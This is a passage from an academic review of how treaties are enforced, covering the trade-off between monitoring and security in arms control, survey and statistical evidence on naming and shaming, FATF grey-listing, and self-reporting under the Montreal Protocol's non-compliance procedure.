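A treaty body that receives confidential confessions would have much the same problem. It could publish the number of breaches without naming the states. This would hide which neighbour is a threat, but a high number might encourage pessimism. Carnegie and Carson's theory therefore supports confidentiality mainly for breaches that are dangerous to others and hard to reverse. It supports publicity for breaches that the state is already correcting, such as most of those before the ozone committee, because other governments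 learn that the rule still holds.

### When monitoring threatens security

A state that has broken no rule may still refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons even though both would save money. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored state.

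In this model, a rival watches a state that might arm in secret. In each period, the rival either offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as going to war or building up its own weapons. The state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to invest in new arms. The investment may not succeed in that period, and monitoring makes the rival more likely to notice it. Under a deal, the rival offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it detects cheating.

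Suppose the deal is worth 20 to the state that might arm, and a period's investment costs 1, has a 10 per cent chance of success and would yield a gain of 60. The expected gain from cheating is 6 − 1 = 5. If detection would cost the state the 20 it gets from the deal, cheating has to come to light at least a quarter of the time to deter it. In the model, new weapons become known as soon as they exist, which accounts for 10 per cent. Monitoring must catch the rest, which requires it to detect about 17 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the requirement rises to about 44 per cent. (The example ignores the small discount for delay.)

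Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, above which the rival would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If the maximum in the example were 30 per cent, the two states could agree on limits for the slower weapon but not for the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum and a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

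They count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring, because a rival can draw conclusions from them that the reporting state did not intend. A self-report could therefore violate the security requirement even if it were accurate and the treaty breach were minor.

Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his many palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed access to both the office and the palaces. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's resistance as evidence of hidden weapons.

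Britain faced a milder version of this problem between the world wars. Governments agreed to limit battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen. The INF Treaty's negotiators avoided the problem at a Soviet missile factory by using a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

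Coe and Vaynman say that their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not how often the trade-off prevented a deal. In the Iraq case, for example, no inspection might have satisfied a government already trying to remove Saddam.

Some of the model's assumptions also fit poorly with the breaches described earlier. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state reveals new weapons as soon as it has them, in order to bargain from strength. But the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons for years, and Israel agreed to keep its nuclear weapons secret. They also assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would make little difference, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished. Zambia's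 double counting was a false alarm caused by the state's own declaration. Every breach in the model is a deliberate attempt to arm, so the model cannot describe a government that discovers an error and wants to correct it.

A trusted third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting a state and telling its rival only whether it had complied. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) make the related argument that states often withhold evidence of violations for fear of exposing intelligence sources or commercial data, and that an international organisation able to protect confidential information can obtain this evidence and act on it. The experience of Iraq suggests that the organisation's security has to cover its staff as well as its files.

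Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring costs nothing to run and that the rival can react quickly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops both assumptions in a model of two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Each can still advance in secret, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to gain an advantage. The other country has to monitor more closely to catch it in time. In Gan's invented scenario, monitoring remains worth its cost until about month 19, or month 32 if it costs half as much. If it costs twice as much, the agreement is not viable even at the start. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the security risk that concerns Coe and Vaynman.

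Gan does not model confession, but the shrinking time limit would apply to confessions too. A confession made a year after a secret advance might satisfy the inequality above and still reach the other country too late for it to respond.

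## Surveys and experiments on reactions to foreign criticism

What a government loses through public exposure (h in the inequality above) includes the approval of its own citizens. Political scientists have estimated this loss with survey experiments. They give participants a story about their own country and randomly select some to also read that foreigners criticised it. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their answers shows the effect of the criticism. Past cases rarely isolate this effect, because governments choose whom to criticise and may pick countries that were about to change anyway.

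### The Paris Agreement experiments

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own pledge to limit climate change and faces no formal penalty for breaking it, so many of the treaty's supporters rely on criticism to keep countries to their word. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested whether criticism would change public opinion in the United States. They ran four experiments on samples resembling the adult population, three in September and October 2018 and one in January 2021. About a fifth of the people they recruited failed questions about what they had just read, but excluding them did not change the main conclusions.

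All participants read about a future in which the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. In the first experiment, which had 2,884 participants, some read that the government passed no new laws, while others read that it passed laws to cut emissions by 5 per cent or by the full 25. Some people in each group also read that many countries had said the United States "should be ashamed of itself". Everyone then said whether they approved of the government's actions overall.

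| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

When the government had partly complied, criticism lowered its approval by 22 points. Otherwise, criticism had almost no effect. Tingley and Tomz had expected this, because people are easiest to persuade when they have mixed feelings. A 5 per cent cut is a reason both to praise the government for acting and to blame it for falling short, and the critics drew attention to the shortfall. Criticism had little effect in the other cases because most people already disapproved of a government that did nothing, and a government that had kept its promise had an obvious defence.

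The pattern arises partly because approval of 17 per cent can't fall by 22 points. The accusation also differed between the groups. When the United States had done too little, critics accused it of breaking its promises, but when it had made the full cut, they could complain only that the cut was small.

A government that moved from partial to full compliance would gain 9 points of approval if there were no foreign criticism, and about 30 if other countries criticised it only when it broke its pledge. Criticism roughly tripled the gain by making partial compliance less popular.

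Every participant was told how far emissions would fall, so these figures measure the effect of criticism when people already know about the breach. When an accuser reveals a hidden breach, news of the breach may matter more than the condemnation. Even without criticism, approval was 56 points lower for a government that did nothing than for one that kept its pledge, though some of that gap must reflect support for the policy itself.

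### Apology, defiance and the identity of the critic

In the second experiment, 1,160 people read that the American government had told its critics they were right, apologised and promised to do more. After a 5 per cent cut, criticism followed by this reply lowered approval by 8 points instead of 22. Tingley and Tomz compare such a government to an accused criminal who wins some forgiveness by apologising. They had also considered that nationalists might resent an apology as a surrender to foreigners, but the reply worked best among Republicans and Independents. Because it combined an apology with a promise, either could have produced the effect. Tingley and Tomz doubt that the public would accept such a reply indefinitely if the government never acted.

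In the third experiment, 1,214 people read a defiant reply, in which the government said that other countries had no right to meddle and were trying to hurt or control the United States. Criticism still lowered approval by 16 points. Defiance had opposite effects on different groups, according to the appendix to *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support*. It reduced the drop in approval from 14 points to 4 among Republicans and from 24 to 9 among Independents, but Democrats disliked the government more after a defiant reply than after criticism alone. Defiance could work well for a president who depended on Republican votes, but it would do little for one seeking support from the whole country.

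The evidence on replies to criticism is a little weaker than the main result. Tingley and Tomz tested each reply on a separate group of participants and compared the results with the first experiment's figures for criticism without a reply, so the comparison depends on the groups being similar.

The last experiment varied the source of the criticism. All 2,878 participants read about a 5 per cent cut, and the criticism came from "many countries", only American allies, only countries that were not allies, or both. The criticism lowered approval by 13 to 19 points, with no significant difference between allies and others. Tingley and Tomz suggest that this distinction may matter less for climate change than for human rights, where other research has found allies more persuasive.

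There are two further possible explanations, both in the experiment's design. Only about 400 people read about each group of critics, so a gap of six points could easily arise by chance. The story also didn't name the countries that were not allies, so they could have been neutral countries like Switzerland or rivals like China. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about criticism from a rival. Criticism from any source also had no effect on Republicans, although it had affected them in 2018, and this difference is unexplained.

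### Backlash and indifference

Elsewhere, researchers have found that criticism has no effect or increases support for what the critics condemn. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist, argued in Public Seminar that criticism of rivals often provokes defiance, while criticism from friends is more credible. Efrat and Yair (2022), in *International rankings and public opinion*, summarise the psychology behind Terman's argument. People draw some of their self-esteem from their nation's standing, so they may take criticism of the country as an attack on themselves. They can then defend the nation's honour by supporting the criticised policy more strongly.

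In a survey experiment, Gruffydd-Jones (2019, *Citizens and Condemnation*) found that foreign pressure over women's rights made Chinese citizens more satisfied with their government's behaviour. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that people saw the dispute as a matter of defending the nation and thought less about the individual women whose rights were at stake.

Earlier researchers had made participants read the criticism whether or not they wanted to. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read a story about American criticism of China's early response to COVID-19. The more nationalist they were, the less likely they were to choose it. The story had little effect on people who wanted to read it. It made people who did not want to read it more positive about their government and country, but not noticeably more satisfied with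 how the government had handled the disease.

A government that controls the press can exploit this difference. If it censors foreign criticism, only the curious will find it, and they are unlikely to rally behind the government. If it wants a backlash, it can put the criticism on front pages, where nationalists will see it too. Over twenty years, *Global Times*, a hawkish state-owned Chinese newspaper, published more than a hundred stories about American criticism of China's human rights record.

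Criticism from a friendly country can also cause backlash in a democracy. The US State Department grades countries each year on their efforts against human trafficking, and in 2021 it moved Israel from the top tier to the second. Efrat and Yair told some of their 1,135 Israeli participants about this demotion and others about an invented fall to the third and lowest tier. They had expected both to increase support for action, since Israelis generally think well of the United States. The real demotion made little difference, but the invented one reduced support for greater efforts against trafficking by 9 percentage points. Naming some developing countries with the same grade nearly reversed that drop, perhaps because a bad grade is less insulting when others share it.

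*Do international rankings affect public opinion?* (Cavari, Efrat and Yair 2024) describes another Israeli experiment, which used rankings on human rights and the environment. Participants accepted good rankings and dismissed poor ones. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* (Egel 2024) reports a similar contrast for a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons. Praise from other countries made Americans more willing to join the treaty, but criticism did not.

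Egel's result is striking because the participants were American, like those who responded to criticism over the Paris Agreement. But the Paris participants were judging a government that had broken a specific promise, while Egel's were deciding whether to make one. The trafficking grades are American judgements of other countries. Criticism may be more persuasive when the government has broken a promise, which would favour using it against treaty breaches. To confirm this, a researcher would have to keep the country and issue the same and vary only whether the government had made a promise.

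Researchers also measured different things. Participants in the Paris experiments judged a government's conduct, while the Israeli participants said how much they supported further efforts against trafficking. People can think less of a government for breaking a promise and still resent foreigners who demand a new policy.

### Why governments criticise anyway

If criticism fails so often, governments may be criticizing other states partly for their own voters. *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* (Bassan-Nygate, 2025) reports two American experiments about a foreign country that violated human rights. Some participants read that the US government had publicly condemned the country at the United Nations. All participants read that the violations continued, so nobody could credit the condemnation with success.

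In the first experiment, with 1,200 people, condemnation raised approval of the American government's handling of the matter from 3 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and belief that the government itself respected human rights from 3.7 to 5.4. In the second, with 3,000 people, approval rose by about 1.4 points, and criticising an ally was at least as popular as criticising another country. Participants in the first experiment who read about the condemnation also saw their government as more moral and more powerful, which may explain the higher approval.

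Bassan-Nygate also found signs that condemning others makes people slightly more tolerant of abuses at home. Opposition to the use of torture by the United States fell from 5.8 to 5.6 in the first experiment. The second experiment gave mixed results, so this finding is much less certain than the rise in approval.

Outside experiments, governments appear to gain only a little support at home from criticising other countries. Using data from more than 70 countries, Bassan-Nygate compared domestic opinion with governments' criticisms in the Universal Periodic Review, a United Nations process in which states examine one another's human rights records. People whose governments criticised more countries were slightly more likely to vote for the party in power. Few voters follow the review, and popular governments may be more willing to criticise, so the link is only suggestive evidence that criticism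 wins support.

Neither experiment included a government that protested in private. An official who does so can't easily win the same approval, because voters don't know about the protest. When Britain and the United States complained privately to Moscow about germ weapons in 1990, they gave up whatever approval a public accusation would have brought them. A government therefore has a reason to prefer public naming even when it thinks a private approach would do more to end the breach.

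### What climate negotiators expect

Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*, surveyed 910 people with experience of the climate negotiations, drawn from those registered for United Nations climate conferences, including diplomats and scientific experts. The questions concerned the agreement's transparency rules, which require countries to report publicly on their goals and progress. Under these rules, critics can often start with a country's own declaration, so self-reporting and public naming work together.

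UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that 77 per cent of those surveyed agreed with using the rules to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to substantially affect climate policy in their own country. Expectations were highest in democracies with good political institutions, strong public concern about climate change, and ambitious and credible pledges, such as those in Europe. The researchers expect a smaller effect in the United States and the smallest in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China.

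Naming would then work best on the countries that need it least. Emily Carlton, who co-wrote the survey, is more hopeful, because cutting emissions is hard even for willing countries and changing circumstances can make it harder. The university gives the example of Europe after Russia cut its gas supplies, when governments had reasons to return to coal but kept to their climate goals. Public scrutiny may have helped, though European Union law also committed them to those goals.

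The negotiators preferred scientists and neutral international organisations as critics. Yet Dannenberg and colleagues point to other studies in which campaign groups and the media were more effective. Carlton notes that official bodies exist to bring countries together and rarely condemn them. The respondents were predicting the effects of a system that many of them had helped to create. Their answers are informed opinion about their own governments, but they may be too favourable to the treaty, their countries or both.

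### From public opinion to confession

A change in public opinion need not change policy. Tingley and Tomz asked about approval of the government's actions, and they note that criticism might do less harm to the popularity of particular politicians, whom voters judge on many other matters. Their participants also had to read about the criticism, while many real voters would never hear of it. Officials may also respond when the public does not. Efrat and Yair recall that Israeli officials were alarmed when the State Department put Israel in the lowest trafficking tier in 2001, and greatly increased their efforts against trafficking. Yet two decades later, a story about the same grade made Israeli citizens less supportive of such efforts.

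Most of the participants lived in the United States or Israel. The Chinese experiments are an important exception, but they measured attitudes towards a government that does not have to win competitive elections. Apart from Egel's, none of these experiments concerned weapons, and Egel's participants considered joining a treaty. None of them tested how citizens respond when a rival accuses their country of cheating on arms control.

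The effect of an apology is the finding most relevant to confession. It suggests that a government already under criticism can reduce the damage by admitting fault. But the fictional government apologised in public, after others had condemned it, for a shortfall that everyone knew about. A state that reports itself in confidence may be revealing something that nobody else has noticed, and it would give up the option of silence. A confession might also make a backlash harder to stir up, because a government that has admitted a breach can't easily dismiss the charge as foreign slander.

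None of these researchers tested whether a promise of confidentiality makes a government more likely to admit a breach. Studies of ordinary citizens cannot answer this question, because citizens do not decide what to tell a treaty body. A test would need officials who knew of a breach, some able to report it in confidence and others only in public. It would also need an independent way to count the breaches that neither group reported.

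## Statistical studies of public criticism and state behaviour

Researchers cannot assign foreign criticism at random outside survey experiments. Critics usually choose targets that behave badly, so criticised governments will tend to have worse records than others even if criticism works well. This selection problem, like the one Downs and colleagues found in high rates of treaty compliance, makes a raw comparison between criticised and uncriticised governments nearly worthless.

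Comparing a government's conduct before and after criticism can mislead researchers about the criticism's effect. Suppose a government tortures more prisoners each year as a civil war gets worse. If campaigners protest and torture keeps rising with the war, the protests appear to have made things worse. Or suppose a fairly mild government has one terrible year, draws criticism and then returns to its usual conduct. The criticism appears to have worked, though the government would have improved anyway.

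Critics also choose targets for political reasons. Hafner-Burton (2008) notes in *Sticks and Stones* that eleven countries had the worst possible score for political violence in 2000, but only three of them were among the ten countries that the campaign group Amnesty International criticised most. Those ten also included Britain and the United States. Powerful countries attract more attention and may find it easier to ignore.

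Most of the statistical research concerns human rights, where critics are numerous and yearly records cover nearly every country. Accusations of cheating on arms treaties are too rare for this kind of analysis.

### Improvement in one area and abuse in another

Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries between 1975 and 2000, in what she describes as the first global statistical analysis of the question. For each year, she counted how many of three sources criticised a country: Amnesty, two Western news magazines (counted as one source) and the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at two kinds of abuse in later years. "Political terror", scored from 0 to 8, covers killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections, are scored from 0 to 6.

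To deal with selection, Hafner-Burton first adjusted for each country's recent record of abuse, wealth, population, wars and form of government. She then tried instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how much criticism a country receives but have no direct effect on how it treats its people. Her instruments for political terror were the size of the armed forces and how often the country missed votes at the United Nations. If they are valid, the differences in criticism that they predict are free of the selection problem. Army size is a doubtful choice, though, because a large army may make repression easier.

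Governments that Amnesty criticised more heavily used slightly more terror the following year. Five years after criticism, terror was higher by about a fifth of a point for each additional source of criticism, while abuses of political rights were slightly lower. After ten years, Hafner-Burton could not distinguish either effect from chance.

She concludes that criticised governments often improve political rights while terror continues or grows. In her main analysis, however, the improvement in political rights was too small to distinguish from chance, and it became clearer only in some additional tests. The instruments used in the terror analysis predicted criticism poorly, and the resulting estimate was also indistinguishable from zero. Her results better support the more modest claim that terror rarely declines after criticism.

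Some of the apparent increase in terror may come from how researchers measure it. The scores come from the US State Department's annual reports. If publicity makes the people who write those reports look harder, recorded torture will rise even when actual torture does not.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the mixed pattern. First, a leader can call an election or pass a law fairly easily but may have little control over police officers and prison guards, which is the managerial school's point about capacity. Second, other leaders may use violence to cancel out reforms made under foreign pressure. During Zimbabwe's 2008 election, for example, Robert Mugabe's supporters beat and tortured the opposition leader, Morgan Tsvangirai, and persecuted his followers until he withdrew.

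The second explanation is worrying for any treaty body that publishes a single measure of conduct, because a government could improve on that measure and compensate by behaving worse in areas the measure doesn't cover.

### Local groups and outside pressure

Criticism from a campaign group may need support from others before it has any effect. Murdie and Davis (2012) tested this in *Shaming and Blaming* with data on more than 400 human rights organisations. The data came from Reuters news reports, broken down into who did what to whom. One entry records a demand that Human Rights Watch made of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. The data covered about 130 states from 1992 to 2004, according to OpenGlobalRights' summary of the research, *Shaming and blaming*.

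Criticism by these organisations led to better treatment of citizens only when the country also had many domestic human rights groups, or when foreign governments, international organisations or prominent outsiders joined in. Outside pressure mattered more than local groups, and it made improvement substantially more likely even where no rights groups operated inside the country. This suggests that outside pressure could influence a closed state even if it bans campaigners, because other governments can still criticise it.

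Researchers can remove part of the selection problem by comparing criticised governments that faced outside pressure with criticised governments that did not, because both groups had attracted critics. But outsiders choose when to join a campaign. If foreign governments tend to join when the target already looks likely to give way, their pressure will predict improvement without causing it. Countries with many local rights groups may also be more open to reform for other reasons.

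Outside pressure can do more than embarrass a government. Murdie and Peksen (2013), in *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions*, found that rights organisations' activities made sanctions against repressive governments more likely. In *The impact of human rights INGO shaming on humanitarian interventions* (2014), they found the same for military intervention in non-Western countries between 1990 and 2005. A government that changes course after a campaign may therefore be more concerned about its trade than its reputation.

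### Criticism from partners and rivals

The United Nations' Universal Periodic Review of human rights avoids part of the selection problem because every member state has to undergo it. Other states make recommendations, and the state under review must publicly accept or decline each one. Terman and Voeten (2017) analysed 41,066 of these recommendations in *The relational politics of shame*.

Researchers found that governments were gentler toward countries they had close relations with. When Tunisia came up for review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 countries that spoke congratulated it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy. France, another donor and the former colonial power, did not mention torture.

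States accepted 96 per cent of the mildest recommendations, which offered praise or asked for very little, but only 56 per cent of those that demanded a definite change. Friendly states ask for less, so a simple count of acceptances would make them look persuasive for that reason alone. Terman and Voeten therefore compared recommendations that were equally demanding and concerned the same kind of right. They also adjusted for fixed differences between countries, since some governments accept nearly everything and some critics are more respected than others.

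States still accepted recommendations from friendly countries more often. A state was about 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation when the critic's voting record at the United Nations was one standard deviation closer to its own. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was 8 points. States were also 5 or 6 points more likely to accept recommendations from countries that supplied them with weapons. The results for military allies and aid donors were less consistent.

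Terman and Voeten explain the pattern by what a government can infer from who criticises it. A government expects its rivals to attack it, so it can dismiss their complaints as hostility, and giving in to them may look weak. A partner has little to gain from causing offence, so if it complains, it probably cares about the issue, and the state under review has a relationship to lose. Americans in the Paris Agreement experiment responded about equally to criticism from allies and other countries, but this does not contradict the explanation, because ordinary citizens have less reason than diplomats to worry about losing an arms contract.

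Governments often accept recommendations without carrying them out. The campaign group UPR Info calculated that, within two and a half years, governments had fully or partly implemented 48 per cent of the recommendations they accepted and 19 per cent of those they did not. This difference may arise because governments accept what they already plan to do. Friendly governments may also know which requests will be welcome, and word or time their criticism accordingly. *State shaming often ineffective*, an article about Terman and Voeten's research from CISAC at Stanford University, reports that criticism often leads to worse behaviour. Data on recommendations cannot establish this, and Terman and Voeten say their findings do not determine the review's effect on human rights practices.

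Terman extended the argument in a 2023 book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*. According to UChicago News' *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, she argues that governments criticise most where criticism is least likely to work, and that it can often make abuses worse. The partners who could be most persuasive have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. If she is right, the average effect of the criticism governments actually make will look poor, even if well-placed criticism from a partner would succeed.

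### A lottery for reviews

The best answer to the selection problem comes from how the United Nations scheduled these reviews. In September 2007 the Human Rights Council drew lots within regional groups to set the order of review for most countries, so a country's turn did not depend on how it was behaving at the time. *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025) used this lottery to compare countries under review with countries that were not, from 2008 to 2020.

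| What a government did that year | Years without a review | Years with a review |
|---|---|---|
| Granted an amnesty to political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Began prosecuting its own officials for human rights abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Set up a truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Governments under review were also less likely to pardon their own officials for past abuses. But killings, torture and overall respect for human rights did not change. Schmidt therefore found no sign of the backlash that Terman and Hafner-Burton describe.

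Schmidt suggests that governments under review take steps that look good and avoid those that might produce new evidence against them. Releasing prisoners is quick and earns praise. For example, Israel announced at its review in October 2013 that it would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that same night. A truth commission investigates a country's past abuses and may uncover unknown ones. Only one truth commission began in a year when its country was under review, though the usual rate would have produced about seven.

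These numbers are small, and the lottery was imperfect because the timing for 56 countries depended on when their terms on the Human Rights Council ended. When Schmidt held those countries' dates fixed in a stricter test, the result for opposition amnesties remained, but those for trials and truth commissions became less certain.

Even so, the fall in truth commissions is the finding in this literature most relevant to self-reporting. Truth commissions are the closest thing in the human rights data to a confession, and governments seem to avoid setting them up under international scrutiny. The effect was strongest in countries where courts place few limits on the government, leaving it free to time such decisions to suit itself. If states treat treaty breaches the same way, they would be less likely to make new admissions during periods of intense public scrutiny.

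Schmidt, like Hafner-Burton, argues that leaders can't quickly stop torture because local officials carry it out, often because they are poorly trained or unsupervised. Most other treaty breaches, such as missile tests or raised import quotas, result from a government's own decisions, which it can reverse. Criticism may therefore change such conduct more easily than the research on torture suggests.

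### Rulings on individual complaints

Some criticism comes from the Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts that oversees a United Nations treaty on civil and political rights. People in many countries can complain to the committee, but it has no power to enforce its rulings. Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, examined the committee's effect on 56 repressive countries that allow such complaints, using 984 cases up to 2016.

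Schoner relied on the delay in the committee's rulings to address selection. The committee takes about four years on average to rule, and a government cannot reliably predict the timing, so a ruling is less likely than an ordinary protest to coincide with a sudden rise in abuse. Schoner also used a measure of repression that allows for human rights monitors becoming stricter over time.

Respect for the most basic rights, such as freedom from torture and unlawful killing, improved slightly in the year of a ruling against the government. Filing a complaint had no such effect. The improvement came from cases in which an organisation or lawyer represented the victim, which agrees with Murdie and Davis's finding that the effect of criticism depends on somebody taking it up. In Algeria, a small organisation of families of the disappeared has filed 15 complaints and takes the results to European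 institutions and the press. The group's spokesperson says the government dislikes the attention, but the government has carried out none of the committee's 44 decisions on Algerian cases, according to an Al Jazeera article that Schoner quotes.

The improvement was no longer statistically significant when Schoner adjusted for both criticism from other sources and fixed differences between countries, though this also left fewer years of data. She finds no improvement after rulings that clear a government, but such rulings are rare. The committee found a violation in 398 of the 412 cases about basic rights that it decided on their merits.

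Comparing more studies has not revealed a clearer pattern. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* covers 23 reports, two on mass atrocities and 21 on related matters such as killings of civilians and human rights violations. The findings on whether naming works are mixed, and the museum found limited evidence about which factors make it more effective. Some of the disagreement is probably real, since a warning from an ally is very different from a magazine article. Some must come from the choice of outcome. In Schmidt's data, the review would count as a success if measured by prosecutions but a failure if measured by torture.

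### Public lists that cost money

Some public lists threaten a country's finances as well as its reputation. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 group of large economies created, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them, and a "black list" of countries that are not cooperating. Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions.

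Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks and investors do the enforcing. If they trust the organisation that draws up a list, they may lend less to the countries on it, which gives those countries a reason to change their laws. This would be the kind of naming that the enforcement school expects to work, because it leads to a definite loss.

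Economists disagree about how large the loss is. Selection is again a problem, because listed countries have weak financial regulation, which may put off investors anyway. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) used machine learning to estimate the effect and found a large fall in money coming into listed countries. Earlier researchers had often found little effect. Kudrle, for example, found no systematic effect on 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007.

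Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, review this earlier work and argue that annual figures can hide a sudden change. They compared money flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions. A country's laws and economy seldom change much in so short a time, so the listing probably caused any sharp drop on publication. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of quarterly national income on publication, and by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent over the surrounding months. The effect was largest in poorer countries and those that traded more.

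These figures show a cost, but they don't show that the cost changed anyone's behaviour. A grey-listed government has already promised reforms, and it might have carried them out even without that cost, from embarrassment or because it wanted them. Evidence that banks ignore the list wouldn't prove that shame caused the reforms either. Banks use many other lists and can buy risk profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little from a listing. Ministers may still believe that a listing will drive investors away, and act on that belief.

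The research so far doesn't allow a clean comparison between the effects of shame and financial loss. The Universal Periodic Review carries no financial penalty, but Schmidt found that it changes what governments do, at least where the measures are cheap and visible. FATF listing can apparently cause real financial losses, but Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results do not show less money laundering. Listed governments, too, may pass laws for show. A fair test would measure the same conduct under both kinds of criticism and include countries that do not depend on foreign money.

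Penalties that markets impose are also hard to reverse fully. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A treaty body can forgive a state that corrects a breach, but it can't order banks to resume business there. A government deciding whether to admit a breach would have to allow for losses that continue after it has complied.

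### Breaches that fear of exposure prevents

Defenders of public naming can object that most of these researchers have studied the wrong governments. The main purpose of exposure may be deterrence.

Suppose, for example, that 100 governments would each gain from secretly breaking a rule, but 70 hold back because they fear exposure. The other 30 break it, critics name them, and none changes course. A researcher who studied only those 30 would conclude that naming does not work, although the threat of it prevented 70 breaches. The 30 are also the governments that care least about exposure, so their reaction is a poor guide to how the others would react.

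The objection is sound, and no study described here fully answers it. Measuring deterrence would require comparing governments that face different risks of exposure, whether or not anyone has exposed them. Schmidt's lottery study comes closest. Governments knew their review dates well in advance, but the changes in amnesties, trials and truth commissions did not begin before the year of the review. This suggests that the approach of a scheduled review does little by itself. The study can't rule out a constant deterrent, because every member of the United Nations faces a review every few years. If that prospect restrains all of them equally, comparing countries would not reveal the effect.

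Lagarda and Verastegui found signs that investors and banks began to pull back from countries while the FATF was still evaluating them, before any listing. A study that began on the day of publication would miss that part of the effect. Governments may also change their laws during an evaluation to stay off the list, and a study of listed countries alone would leave them out.

The deterrent effect of public criticism has not been measured, so it cannot be assumed to be large. Hafner-Burton lists countries, including China, Colombia and Iran, where severe abuses persisted through years of worldwide criticism, so deterrence of such abuses is at best far from complete. Fear of exposure can also lead a government to hide its breaches instead of avoiding them, as the shortage of truth commissions suggests. Official records do not show whether a government complied or successfully hid a breach.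 Air measurements offer a better chance of telling the two apart under environmental treaties.

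## The record of self-reporting in environmental treaties

Victor's *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996) describes the protocol as still the only major environmental treaty with a working procedure for handling breaches. The protocol therefore has an unusually long record of states reporting on themselves, and is a fair test of whether states are as candid as the managerial school expects.

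### From a first letter to a decision

Another state, the secretariat or the offending state itself can open a case. Under the procedure in UNEP's *Annex IV*, the secretariat sends a state's accusation to the accused state within two weeks, and the accused state normally has three months to reply. A state that the secretariat questions also has about three months to answer before the matter goes to the committee. Under paragraph 4, a state that reports itself only has to explain in writing why it cannot comply.

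The committee then discusses the case, often with a representative of the state present. It may also gather information inside a country that invites it, but UNEP recorded in July 2026 that a secretariat official knew of no occasion when it had done so. When a state has actually exceeded its limits, the committee usually asks for a plan of action with dated targets and supporting policies.

Members sometimes reject a plan. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines reported refrigerant consumption for 2024 equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 25,280, and at first proposed to return to compliance in 2034. Several members thought this far too slow, and in June 2026 the country submitted a new plan to comply by 2027. That plan would still let it consume up to 36,002 tonnes in 2026, so a state can exceed its treaty limit while doing what the committee expects.

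In the last step, the committee drafts a decision for the annual meeting of the parties. The draft names the state, gives the size of the excess and lists the state's promises. As long as the state keeps them, the other parties treat it "in the same manner as a party in good standing". If it breaks them, they may consider stronger measures, such as cutting off its supply of the chemical. The parties choose from a list that runs from assistance through formal cautions to the suspension of treaty rights.

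In July 2026 the committee used nearly identical wording for Israel, which had reported itself, and Saint Vincent, which had not. Israel's draft repeated the sentence about continued international assistance, although the Protocol's aid fund serves only developing countries and the treaty does not class Israel as one. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the penalties for confessing and for being found out were both small and about the same.

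### How often states report themselves

The committee was set up in 1990 but received no formal submissions until 1995, when five states filed at once, all about themselves. Thirty years later, self-submissions were still rare. In autumn 2025 the secretariat identified 16 parties whose own figures suggested a breach, according to UNEP. Of the 17 recommendations the committee made at its meeting that autumn, only the one on Israel mentions a self-submission, according to UNEP's list. By July 2026 the secretariat had found eight parties with apparently excessive figures for 2025, and the committee recorded no new self-submissions.

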